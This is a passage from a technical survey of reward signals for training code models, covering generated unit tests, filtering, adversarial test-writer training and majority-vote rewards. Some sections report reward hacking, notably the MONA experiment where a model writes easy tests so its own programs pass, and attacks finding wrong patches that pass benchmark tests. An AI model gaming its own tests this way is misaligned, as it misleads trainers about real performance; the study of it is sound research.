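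A test is kept only if GPT-4o-mini's prediction matches the output of the Qwen program. This should remove most made-up outputs, since two models seldom invent the same one. But it also removes correct tests that expose a bug in the Qwen program. Suppose that program merges intervals using < instead of <=, and GPT-4o-mini correctly predicts [1,5] for [1,3] and [3,5]. The program fails this test, so the filter deletes the test. Only tests in which no intervals touch are kept, and the finished suite can't detect the bug. The policies in *ACECODER* were smaller Qwen models, which may well tend to write the same bugs as the model used for filtering.

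Training with this all-or-nothing reward or with a reward model built from the same tests raised the average score of two instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter models by 2.1 and 0.7 points. A base model, which had no instruction tuning, improved by over 25% in 80 steps on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions. Much of that gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. None of these figures isolates the filter's contribution.

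### Outputs from known correct programs

Tests are easier to generate for programming contest problems, because contest archives hold many submissions that passed the organizers' hidden tests. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept only problems with at least two known solutions, explicitly to avoid the oracle problem. The main procedure in *HARDTESTGEN* also requires correct human programs, which exist for 68% of the problems collected from 13 contest sites. These methods mostly add better test inputs.

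*HARDTESTGEN* combines several kinds:

- ten small inputs that a model writes directly, in imitation of the examples in the problem
- 20 random inputs from a generator program that respects the stated ranges
- for problems with answers such as "yes" and "no", ten inputs for each possible answer in place of the random ones, so that the suite doesn't consist almost entirely of "yes" cases
- ten inputs for each of several ways in which a plausible but flawed program might fail

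In one problem, a program must compute the total length of the paths from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, and it finishes in time on a random tree because the paths are short. If the tree is a single chain of 100,000 nodes, it needs about five billion steps. Random inputs would almost never include such a chain, so the model has to think of the naive program before it can write a test that catches it.

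*HARDTESTGEN* gets the expected outputs by running up to eight human-written programs and looking for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Fu and colleagues run two programs under the contest's time and memory limits and keep the inputs that produce identical outputs. If the generator crashes or the programs disagree, the model is given the error and revises the generator, up to three times. This produces 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

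In this setting, comparing two programs' outputs mainly checks the input. Two correct programs can't disagree on a valid input that has only one right answer, so a disagreement suggests that the input is invalid or that several answers are acceptable. Agreement is weaker evidence that the input is valid, because two programs may handle an invalid input the same way. For example, two solutions that use the standard sorting method may return the same meaningless output for the interval [5,2], which ends before it starts. *HARDTESTGEN* therefore also has a model write a *validator*, a program that checks each input against the problem's constraints.

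About a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have more than one acceptable answer. Comparing outputs exactly would reject many correct programs for these problems, so each one needs its own checking program. When Fu and colleagues had a model write checkers for 700 problems, 334 of the first drafts passed more than 95% of their trial cases. A second round of review raised the number to 426, leaving 39% of the problems without a usable checker.

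The software that runs the tests can cause errors too. Fu and colleagues ran the public tests for 8,234 problems in two sandboxes, which isolate untrusted code from the rest of the machine. In their own sandbox, 7,058 problems passed, 207 more than in Firejail, a widely used sandbox.

### Tests aimed at nearly correct programs

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, let actual wrong programs guide the search for inputs. Their method, RobustTests, works like this:

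1. A model writes many programs for a problem. The method keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all, with one program for each distinct pattern of passes and failures.
2. The model sees batches of these faulty programs and writes inputs intended to break them.
3. A model-written validator discards invalid inputs, and a reference program supplies the expected outputs. A test stays only if at least one faulty program fails it.
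4. The method groups the tests by which faulty programs they catch, then picks tests from each group in turn. This keeps the suite from catching the same bug over and over.

They used the result to train Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 moderately difficult contest problems and compared it with other ways of generating tests, using about 40 tests per problem. CodeContests+ uses model-written generators and validators, and CodeContests-O revises its tests after running them on correct and incorrect programs. The scores come from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of contest problems.

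| Tests used in training | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a model | All or nothing | 65.75 |
| *HARDTESTGEN* | All or nothing | 65.25 |
| CodeContests+ | All or nothing | 65.41 |
| CodeContests-O | All or nothing | 66.21 |
| RobustTests | All or nothing | 67.84 |
| RobustTests | Partial credit | 68.39 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as about three points, but part of it comes from the different reward. With the same reward, RobustTests beat the best alternative by 1.6 points. The four alternatives scored within a point of each other, even though they build their tests in very different ways. With only one score per method, it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

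The partial-credit reward is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests passed. It is meant to reduce the effect of wrong tests. If one faulty test makes a full pass impossible, a program that passes 39 of 40 tests still scores higher than one that passes 20. Consistent with this, partial credit added 1.2 points when the researchers left out the validator, but only about half a point when they used it. Changing the 0.1 multiplier to anything between 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference, probably because GRPO rescales the rewards in a group where every rollout passes some tests but not all. This rescaling also brings the risks described earlier for partial credit on properties.

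The validator rejected about 30% of the raw tests, but when the researchers inspected the accepted ones by hand, about 10% were still invalid. The reference program had run on all of these without failing, so running it could not expose them. If the invalid tests were spread evenly and each rejected correct programs, only 1.5% of 40-test suites would have none, and programs would hardly ever earn the all-or-nothing reward. Since training worked, the invalid tests probably cluster on a minority of problems. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach mainly suits tasks with a known solution, so it doesn't help where a reference is missing.

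### How many wrong programs pass

DeepMind's 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a system for solving contest problems, reported that 62% of the accepted programs the researchers inspected were wrong when the tests came only from contest sites. The researchers reduced this to 4% by generating more tests through small random changes to existing inputs, such as adding one to a number or swapping two characters. Both figures are shares of accepted programs, so they are not false-positive rates in the sense used here.

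The new tests, published in a dataset called CodeContests, had other faults. More than 40% of the programs they accepted were correct but too slow for the contest. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a later audit in which only 67.1% of the randomly changed tests had valid inputs. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected nearly every correct submission, a fault that can't be detected by measuring accepted programs alone.

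Their own measurements used wrong submissions by human contestants. On 257 problems from the same dataset, the original tests accepted an average of 8.27% of these submissions, and the rate was above 5% for 81 problems. For one problem, the tests accepted 71% of 7,627 wrong submissions.

For programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model, *HARDTESTGEN* improved on existing test suites by about 11 points in precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and by about as much in recall, the share of correct programs that are accepted. On harder problems, the gain in precision reached 40 points. These figures are easier to interpret than AlphaCode's because they reflect both incorrect programs accepted and correct programs rejected.

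Tests for larger software tasks are no more reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for at least a quarter of the tasks in R2E-Gym, a set of training environments. The same attacker had already found such patches on SWE-bench Verified, where a single attempt was enough for 18.4% of the tasks. A policy's ordinary mistakes would pass less often, because the attacker deliberately searches for wrong patches that pass.

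### Tests that reject correct programs

In the same audit, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair leaky suites were defective. They rejected the reference patch, which is correct, and so replaced false positives with false negatives. A trainer who has a reference patch can catch defective tests by running them on the patch before using them. Without a reference patch, the only sign of the defect may be a task that the policy never solves.

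Tests generated from faulty code can also encode its faults as expected behavior. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 past changes to three large Python projects and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault.

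The set-up makes this outcome likely because the model, like current test-writing tools, revised each test until it passed on the code it was given, and a test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault. The few tests that revealed faults were those the model had failed to "fix" within six rounds. Faulty code also seems to mislead the model even without this revision. Charoosaei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on single functions, where writing tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%.

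This matters for training whenever the test writer can see the policy's program. If that program has a bug, the tests may require the same bug, which can make J negative. *HARDTESTGEN* and Chambon and colleagues show the test writer a verified human solution instead, which largely avoids the problem but again requires a reference. Hiding the code isn't always enough. Liang and colleagues point out that if a model writes a description from buggy code, tests based on that description still come from the buggy code.

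### Removing false positives without losing correct programs

Chambon and colleagues had to deal with both kinds of error at once. They wanted to train models to write fast programs, and they needed reliable correctness tests so that training would not reward fast but wrong programs. For each problem, they gave a model the description and one verified solution, and the model wrote ten input generators that produced 15 inputs each. They then ran up to ten verified human programs on each set of 15 inputs and accepted the set if at least two programs gave identical outputs on all 15. About 73% of the sets passed.

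On the 257 problems, the added tests reduced the average share of wrong submissions accepted from 8.27% to 2.11%, but they also reduced the average share of correct submissions accepted from 99.99% to 89.98%. Calculated from these averages, J falls slightly, from 0.92 to 0.88. The added tests can still be worthwhile on hard tasks. If 10% of a policy's programs are correct, the same averages imply that the share of rewarded programs that are wrong drops from 43% to 17%.

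The averages combine very different cases. On 121 problems the added tests rejected no additional correct submissions, while on 20 problems they rejected more than half. The researchers inspected some problems by hand:

| Problem | Wrong submissions accepted, before and after | Correct submissions accepted, after | What they found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.9%, 0% | 98.3% | Three "correct" submissions had real bugs | Keep |
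| 20 | 0%, 0% | 92.7% | The rejected submissions had real bugs | Keep |
| 77 | 20.3%, 3.0% | 80.5% | A hard problem with many details the old tests missed | Keep |
| 67 | 5.3%, 0% | 11.8% | The new inputs were too large for most correct programs | Drop |
| 97 | 27.6%, 0% | 48.0% | A new input broke the problem's rules | Drop |
| 88 | 2.0%, 0% | 18.2% | The new tests stayed too strict even after filtering | Drop |

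The tests for problem 67 now reject 15 of the 17 correct submissions, so a policy would get almost no reward for solving it. The problem seems to have improved if we look only at wrong submissions, because the tests now reject all of them.

Chambon and colleagues turned these cases into rules. They first delete any test on which more than 20% of the correct submissions time out, or more than 40% crash or give a different answer. To avoid deleting a whole suite, they cap removals at 25% of its tests for timeouts and 30% for other failures. They then drop the entire problem if fewer than five correct submissions remain, if the new tests reject more than 25% of the correct submissions, or if the tests still accept more than 5% of the wrong ones.

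Problem 77 shows why the 25% limit isn't stricter. Its new tests reject 30 of 154 correct submissions (19.5%) and accept 3.0% of the wrong ones, so the problem passes both limits. A 10% limit would have removed it, along with other hard problems where better tests matter most. The rules also remove problems that nobody managed to repair. For one of these, the original tests accepted 61% of the wrong submissions, and the model wrote no usable set of new tests. The rules left 3,061 of 3,928 problems. Later filtering, which also required every problem to have larger tests for measuring speed, reduced the number to 2,723.

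Training with the added correctness tests did not visibly improve correctness. On LiveCodeBench, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with them solved 55.3% of the problems, compared with 56.4% for the same model trained with the original tests. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 42.6% with the added tests and 44.2% with the original ones. Both differences are well within the uncertainty of about four points that Chambon and colleagues estimate for a test set of this size. The filtered tests still made speed rewards usable, which was their main purpose, but these results are not evidence that a stricter suite teaches a model to write more correct programs.

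### Training on leaky tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct test of how leaky suites affect training. It uses MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 generated tests per problem. One group of models trained on 250 problems with the original tests as the reward. The other group trained on the same problems, with the same random seeds and number of steps, but with only the extra tests as the reward. The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps with five seeds, and Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance.

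The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out problems, the models trained with them finished only 0.20 points behind the others. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind, so a large loss is unlikely. The comparison even favored the extra tests, because the held-out problems were scored with the same kind of test. In experiments with two other small models, the possible loss also stayed below Zhang's limit of 1.5 points.

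Part of the inflation may not be real error. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests had rejected in the main experiment and could confirm that 47.6% were wrong. The shares for the two other model families were 45.4% and 62.8%. Some of the extra tests therefore reject acceptable programs. But roughly half of the disputed rewards did go to programs with real bugs, and the models still did not get noticeably worse.

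The evidence suggests that training selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. The share of false positives was at its long-run level within the first few steps and didn't grow, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. The 55 wrong programs in the largest group of false positives were all different and showed no sign of a common trick.

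The structure of the errors helps explain this. A program that mishandles negative numbers passes only where the tests contain none, so the policy has no trigger that works across problems. Correct programs also pass a leaky suite, so a wrong program gets no advantage over a correct one in the same group, and if all eight rollouts pass, there is no update. The wrong reference answers that Zhu and Kang studied were more harmful because they took the reward away from correct answers. On problems that the policy can't yet solve, however, a wrong program may be the only one in its group to pass, so leaky tests could do more damage there than they did on MBPP.

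Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short functions and short training runs. Within that range, an audit that takes little compute can show before training which test suites accept wrong programs. It samples 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. Problems with higher counts tended to have more false rewards later, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing only the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false positives.

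## Training the test writer together with the programmer

A test suite written before training doesn't change as the policy learns. Once the policy stops making the mistakes that the suite catches, every rollout passes and training stalls, even if other bugs remain. Trainers can instead have a second model, the *tester*, write new tests during training and reward it for writing good ones. The policy that writes the programs is called the *programmer*, though often a single model does both jobs with different prompts. A test is *valid* if its expected output is correct.

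If a task has no trusted tests or reference program, any program or test may be wrong. The reward then has to be based on the pattern of passes and failures when every program is run on every test.

### Choosing programs and tests that agree

Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced CodeT in 2022 to choose among programs that a model has already written. CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, and selects the group with the highest score.

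Suppose a model writes six programs and four tests for the interval task. Three of the programs have the < bug, and one test contains the same mistake, because it expects touching intervals to stay separate.

| Programs | [1,3], [2,5] → [1,5] | [1,3], [4,5] → unchanged | [1,3], [3,5] → [1,5] | [2,4], [4,6] → unchanged (invalid) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | pass | pass | pass | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
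| 3 with the < bug | pass | pass | fail | pass | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 1 that returns a single spanning interval | pass | fail | pass | fail | 1 × 2 = 2 |

CodeT selects the buggy programs. Without the invalid test, the correct and buggy groups would tie at 6. If one of the three buggy programs had been correct instead, the correct group would have won by 9 to 6. CodeT therefore handles unrelated mistakes well, such as the spanning interval, but not a mistake that is common in both programs and tests. A model that misreads a description may well make the same mistake in both.

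### When more tests help

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out when generated tests favor correct programs. Their method, CURE, scores a program by the number of generated tests it passes. They define *reward precision* as the probability that a correct program scores higher than a wrong one.

Let $v$ be the probability that a test is valid. A wrong program passes a valid test with probability $q_1$ and an invalid test with probability $q_0$. The calculation assumes that a correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one. Each test then changes the correct program's lead in one of three ways:

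- The lead grows by 1 if the test is valid and the wrong program fails it, which has probability $v(1-q_1)$.
- The lead shrinks by 1 if the test is invalid and the wrong program passes it, which has probability $(1-v)q_0$.
- Otherwise both programs pass or both fail, and the lead stays the same.

The average change per test is

$$\mu = v(1-q_1) - (1-v)q_0$$

If μ is positive, reward precision with m independent tests is at least $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$, so it approaches 100% as m grows. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to outscore the correct one. The quantity μ equals the correct program's chance of passing a randomly chosen test minus the wrong program's, so it is J for a verifier that runs one such test.

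For example, suppose 60% of tests are valid, and a wrong program passes half of the valid tests and 10% of the invalid ones. Then μ is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. With 16 tests, the correct program scores higher about 96% of the time, although the formula guarantees only a 13% chance. Now suppose the invalid tests contain the same mistake as the wrong program, so the program passes 80% of them. Then μ is 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02, and more tests no longer help.

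CURE therefore assumes that wrong tests rarely favor wrong programs. In one experiment, wrong programs passed only 9.1% of invalid tests, so the assumption seems reasonable on average. Wang and colleagues expect it to fail when few tests are valid, when the description is ambiguous, or when a task has only two possible answers. If the answer is yes or no, a program and a test that are both wrong about the same input must agree.

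CURE estimates μ for each test and rewards the tester with that estimate. If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. Suppose 6 of 16 programs are correct. If all six pass a test and seven of the ten wrong programs fail it, the tester earns 7. If every program passes, the tester earns 0. If a correct program fails and four wrong programs pass, the tester earns −4.

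This calculation requires knowing which programs are correct. CURE's main experiments used about 4,500 contest problems with trusted tests, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. The trusted tests also supplied the programmer's reward. CURE needs no reference programs, but its main setting does need a trusted oracle.

For models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training raised the share of valid tests by 37.8 percentage points on average and the share of correct programs by 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter tester, which had itself been trained with trusted tests, as the only source of reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. After 150 steps, that model had improved about as much as one trained directly with trusted tests.

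### Training without trusted tests

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, trained both roles without any trusted tests or reference programs. For each problem, a single model writes eight programs and eight tests, and the method runs every program on every test. The rewards then work like this:

1. A *selector*, such as CodeT's rule, chooses a set of programs that are probably correct.
2. Each selected program earns 1, and the others earn 0.
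3. The method picks one selected program at random. A test earns 1 if this program passes it.
4. The method makes *mutants* of the same program, which are copies with small automatic changes. The test earns a further reward in proportion to the share of mutants that fail it.
5. A test that can't run loses 1.

The mutants discourage trivial tests. Replacing ≤ with < in a correct interval-merging program creates a mutant that only a test with touching intervals can catch. But if the selected program already has the < bug, one of its mutants may be the correct program. The tester then gets extra reward for an invalid test that the correct program fails.

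Before training, Fan and colleagues also filter out problems that would provide little information. They treat the pass-fail results as a matrix of ones and zeros and calculate its *rank*, the number of linearly independent rows. If every program passes every test, the rank is 1, and if every program fails every test, it is 0. They kept only problems with a rank of at least 2, which left between 990 and 1,396 of the 5,000 problems, depending on the model. The filter can't detect shared errors. For example, it would keep the problem in the interval table above because the table has rank 3.

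The table below gives three models' average scores on code-writing benchmarks. B⁴ is a selector that compares possible ways of dividing the programs and tests into right and wrong. It uses fixed prior assumptions, including that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Programmer only, with a fixed set of generated tests | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
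| Programmer only, with new tests at each step | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder with CodeT | 20.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| ZeroCoder with B⁴ | 19.5 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| ZeroCoder with B⁴ recalibrated on ten labeled problems | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Trusted programs and tests | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

Every model scored higher when both roles were trained than when only the programmer was. But the programmer-only runs used an all-or-nothing reward, which is more vulnerable to invalid tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training the test writer and how much from using a selector.

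The choice of selector matters, but it is hard to make without labels. On the largest model, B⁴ with slightly different prior beliefs scored 36.3 instead of 39.8. Fan and colleagues also found that fixed selectors can become less accurate during training, which they call *selector drift*, because a rule that suits the untrained model's programs and tests may not suit the trained model's. To correct for this, they try 80 settings of B⁴ on ten labeled problems before each step and use the best one. The resulting scores came within about a point of full supervision.

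Removing the mutation reward lowered the largest model's score from 42.2 to 35.3, barely above its starting point. The two smaller models lost 1.9 and 2.5 points. The filter also helped, although a stricter version did worse than the standard one, probably because it left only 428 problems for the largest model. These ablations all used the version with ten labeled problems, so they are only indirect evidence about the label-free version.

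Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the largest model's score dropped from 39.8 to 37.1 when the researchers added the ten labeled problems to training but left B⁴ fixed, and there is no obvious reason why a few correct labels should lower the score.

### Trivial tests and invalid tests

A tester that earns a reward when programs pass its tests can write trivial tests. In the interval task, it could give a single interval as the input and expect it back unchanged. If the tester earns a reward when programs fail, it can write invalid tests, for example by claiming that [1,3] and [2,5] merge into [7,9]. In both cases all the programs get the same result, so the programmer learns nothing. An invalid test that matches a common bug does more harm, as in the CodeT example.

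In CURE's experiments, Wang and colleagues tried a cooperative reward that gave a test a score of 1 whenever all the correct programs passed it, regardless of how many wrong ones also passed. Wrong programs then passed 42.2% of valid tests and 14.7% of invalid tests, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward.

Three other methods reward the tester for breaking programs. In *ATGEN* (2025), Li, Dai and colleagues give the tester a description and a faulty program, and reward it for predicting a correct output and for making the program fail. They compared rewarding any input that broke the program, even if the expected output was wrong, with rewarding only valid tests that broke it.

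| Reward for breaking the program | Inputs that break it | Valid tests | Valid tests that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the expected output is wrong | 62.6% | 44.7% | 30.1% |
| Only if the test is valid | 47.5% | 67.7% | 29.7% |

The inputs most likely to break a program are often unusual cases, whose correct outputs are also hard for the tester to predict. Changing the reward shifted the balance between the tests' difficulty and validity but did not produce more useful tests.

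Li and colleagues then tried to improve the tester by making its targets harder. They sampled programs from GPT-4o-mini until they found one that passed the tester's current test but failed trusted tests. This raised the share of valid tests that broke the program from 34.0% to 37.0%, a small gain compared with the earlier rise from 14.4% to 34.0% through ordinary reinforcement learning. Collecting GPT-4o-mini's natural mistakes worked better than asking it to hide bugs deliberately. ATGEN trains only the tester, not the GPT-4o-mini programmer.

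*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains the programmer and the tester as separate models, against each other. The tester sees the program it is trying to break, and half of its reward depends on the validity of its tests and half on their difficulty. Rewarding difficulty alone lowered a combined measure of validity and bug detection from 7.14 to 3.94, while rewarding validity alone led the tester to write trivial tests.

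Seeing the program lets the tester target a particular bug. One program that was supposed to find all distinct sets of three numbers with a given sum returned some sets twice, yet passed the human-written tests. After training, the tester wrote inputs with many repeated numbers, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which expose the bug. Hiding the programs from the tester lowered the programmer's average benchmark score from 57.0% to 55.0%.

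*Code-A1* also saves and reuses tests that earlier programs failed, so that the programmer doesn't bring back old bugs. A 1.5-billion-parameter programmer improved from 51.2% to 57.0%, slightly above the 56.2% it reached with human-written tests. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage over human-written tests was only about a third of a percentage point.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, first train the tester to write valid tests. In this stage, it earns a reward for any valid test that it hasn't copied from the problem's examples. Once about 75% of its tests earn this reward, a test must also make one of the policy's recent wrong programs fail. When training started with the harder requirement, the tester earned almost no rewards for many steps.

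Xu and colleagues also prove that choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes reliable as tests are added, under a stricter condition than CURE's. For every wrong program, the share of tests that are valid and that the program fails must exceed the share that are invalid. This condition allows for the worst case, in which every invalid test favors the wrong program. In the CURE example with μ = 0.26, the shares are 30% and 40%, so the condition fails even though the tests are useful on average.

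The methods differ most in what they use to decide whether a test is valid:

| Method | What decides that a test is valid | What rewards the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, main experiments | Programs that pass all the trusted tests | Trusted tests |
| ZeroCoder, label-free | A program that the selector chose | The selector |
| Code-A1 | A reference solution | Generated tests, with wrong outputs corrected by the reference |
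| ATGEN | A reference solution | Nothing, because only the tester learns |
| Two-stage method | A reference solution | Trusted tests |

The three adversarial methods therefore don't solve the oracle problem during training. With a reference solution, the tester could write only inputs and the reference could supply the expected outputs. When *Code-A1* tried this, the programmer's average score was 56.6%, almost the same as with the full method. But the tester became much worse at writing complete tests, which matters if the aim is to use it later on tasks without a reference. Even with the full method, only about 37% of the largest tester's tests were valid on a separate benchmark of real-world functions. Such tests would be a poor source of reward unless the invalid ones could be removed.

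Learning to write tests may still help a model write programs. In the two-stage experiments, only trusted tests were used to score the programs, yet a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to program better when it was also trained to write tests. The model-written tests also became more useful for choosing among finished programs. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems when it used its own tests to choose among 32 of its programs, and 46.0% when it used the tests supplied with each problem. After training, it solved 48.8% using its own tests, although its programs had also improved.

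### When one model writes both tests and code

*Code-A1* uses separate models for the programmer and the test writer, arguing that a single model might write easy tests for its own programs, but it reports no experiment on this. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model's own tests determine its later reward.

The researchers trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on short Python problems in two steps. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests, and another language model rated their correctness but not how much of the problem they covered. In the second step, the model wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The researchers measured the program's real quality with high-quality tests that they did not use in training.

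Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for rewards earned in the second. The model therefore learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. In some sets, every test had the same expected output. In the interval task, for example, ten different inputs could all merge into [1,5], and a program that always returned [1,5] would pass every test. The training reward became high, but performance on the separate tests remained poor.

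The remedy, which gives the paper its name, is *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. It uses the same rewards but credits each step only with its own reward. The step that writes the tests is therefore not rewarded for making the program easier to write. Only the rating of the tests, the "non-myopic approval", can take later consequences into account. Models trained this way received a lower training reward but did better on the separate tests, and this held across ten random seeds for each method.

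The set-up was somewhat artificial because the model was already good at these problems. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. The remedy also doesn't stop exploits within a single step. In the second step, the model can see its tests and could write a program that returns each expected output without solving the problem. And because the rating doesn't depend on coverage, the model has no particular reason to write demanding tests.

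CURE and ZeroCoder already calculate separate advantages for programs and tests, so a test gets no direct credit for a program's reward. This may not prevent exploitation if the test's own reward depends on what the programs do. In another *MONA* experiment, on loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task and used the result to score the first step. The policy learned to exploit this reward even though each step was optimized separately. Similarly, ZeroCoder rewards a test partly because the model's own program passes it, which could encourage easy tests. This makes the mutation reward important.

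A tester can also write incomplete tests without any such incentive. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in large codebases and to write tests that reproduce them. A test earned a reward if it failed on the original code and passed after the reference repair. Such a test distinguishes those two versions, but it may still pass on a wrong repair.

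During training, Yang and colleagues found occasional false positives of this kind, in which the rewarded test did not fully cover the reported bug. Suppose someone reports that the interval program fails to merge touching intervals. A test with only [1,3] and [3,5] fails before the correct repair and passes after it, so it earns the reward. But it would also accept a repair that merges only the first touching pair in a list. Trainers could make the reward stricter by collecting several wrong repairs and requiring the test to reject them, much as the adversarial methods do.

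In *Kimi-Dev*, trusted tests scored the repairs during training, so these errors did not directly lead to rewards for wrong repairs. They matter more after training, when the model uses its own tests to choose among its repairs. With one repair and one test per issue, it solved 48.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and with 40 of each it solved 60.4%. Choosing among the same repairs with the trusted tests would have solved more issues, so the model sometimes wrote a correct repair but failed to select it using its own tests.

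## Rewarding the majority answer

A trainer with a mathematics question and no answer key can have the policy answer the question many times and compare the answers with one another, since there is no older program to compare them with and there are no tests to run.

### Choosing an answer by vote

*Self-consistency*, a method from 2022, uses this comparison to choose a final answer. The model solves the same question several times, with enough randomness that the solutions differ. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and picks the most common one. This works if correct solutions tend to agree and wrong ones make different mistakes.

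Voting helps up to a point. He and colleagues give figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. The winning answer was correct on 33.2% of competition problems with two samples, 45.7% with eight, 49.9% with 64 and 50.8% with 1,024. (They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the other scores in the same table match published results for AMC, an easier competition.)

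### Using the vote as a reward

Self-consistency leaves the model unchanged. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained the model on the result of the vote. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, and the method needs only the questions. For each question:

1. The policy produces 64 rollouts.
2. A program extracts their final answers and takes the most common one, $\hat a$, as the label.
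3. The method keeps 32 of the rollouts for training and scores each one by comparing its answer $a_i$ with the label:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

4. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, and the optimizer changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected reward:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, E[r]$$

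where η is the learning rate. The policy votes again each time a question comes up, so the labels can improve as the policy does.

The reward does not depend on how close the vote was. If three rollouts answer 12 and two answer 7, each 12 earns 1, the same as in a unanimous vote, and each 7 earns 0. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the method for discarding this information, since a correct answer may well be in the minority on a hard question.

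### Rewards for confidence

Other rewards use the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own words. One of them, *self-certainty*, measures how far the policy's prediction of each next token is from a uniform guess:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

x is the question, y is the rollout, |y| is its length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's prediction given the text so far. U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

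An entropy reward penalizes uncertainty directly:

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The entropy H is high when many tokens are about equally likely. If the policy gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, H is 0.69. If it gives one of them 90% and the other 10%, H falls to 0.33, so the reward goes up.

Neither formula requires a final answer that a program can extract and compare, so trainers can also apply both to prose. But like the majority reward, both rely on the policy being right more often when it is more certain.

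### Correct rewards from a wrong label

A majority reward can be accurate even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose the true answer is 7 and eight rollouts give these answers:

| Answer | 12 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 31 | 44 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label, 12, is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong answer correctly gets no reward because it differs from the wrong label.

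High reward accuracy can be misleading, though. With a perfect verifier, this group would produce no update, because every rollout would score 0. The majority reward gives each 12 an advantage of +1.73 and the other answers −0.58, so training reinforces only a wrong answer. A rollout that answered 7 would also have received −0.58. If all eight rollouts later answer 12, all eight rewards will be wrong, and the group will produce no update to correct the mistake because the rewards are identical.

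The majority reward is a perfect verifier (J = 1) on questions where the majority is right. Where the majority is wrong, the reward rejects every correct rollout, so J equals the negative of the false-positive rate. That rate is low when the wrong answers are scattered and rises as they converge.

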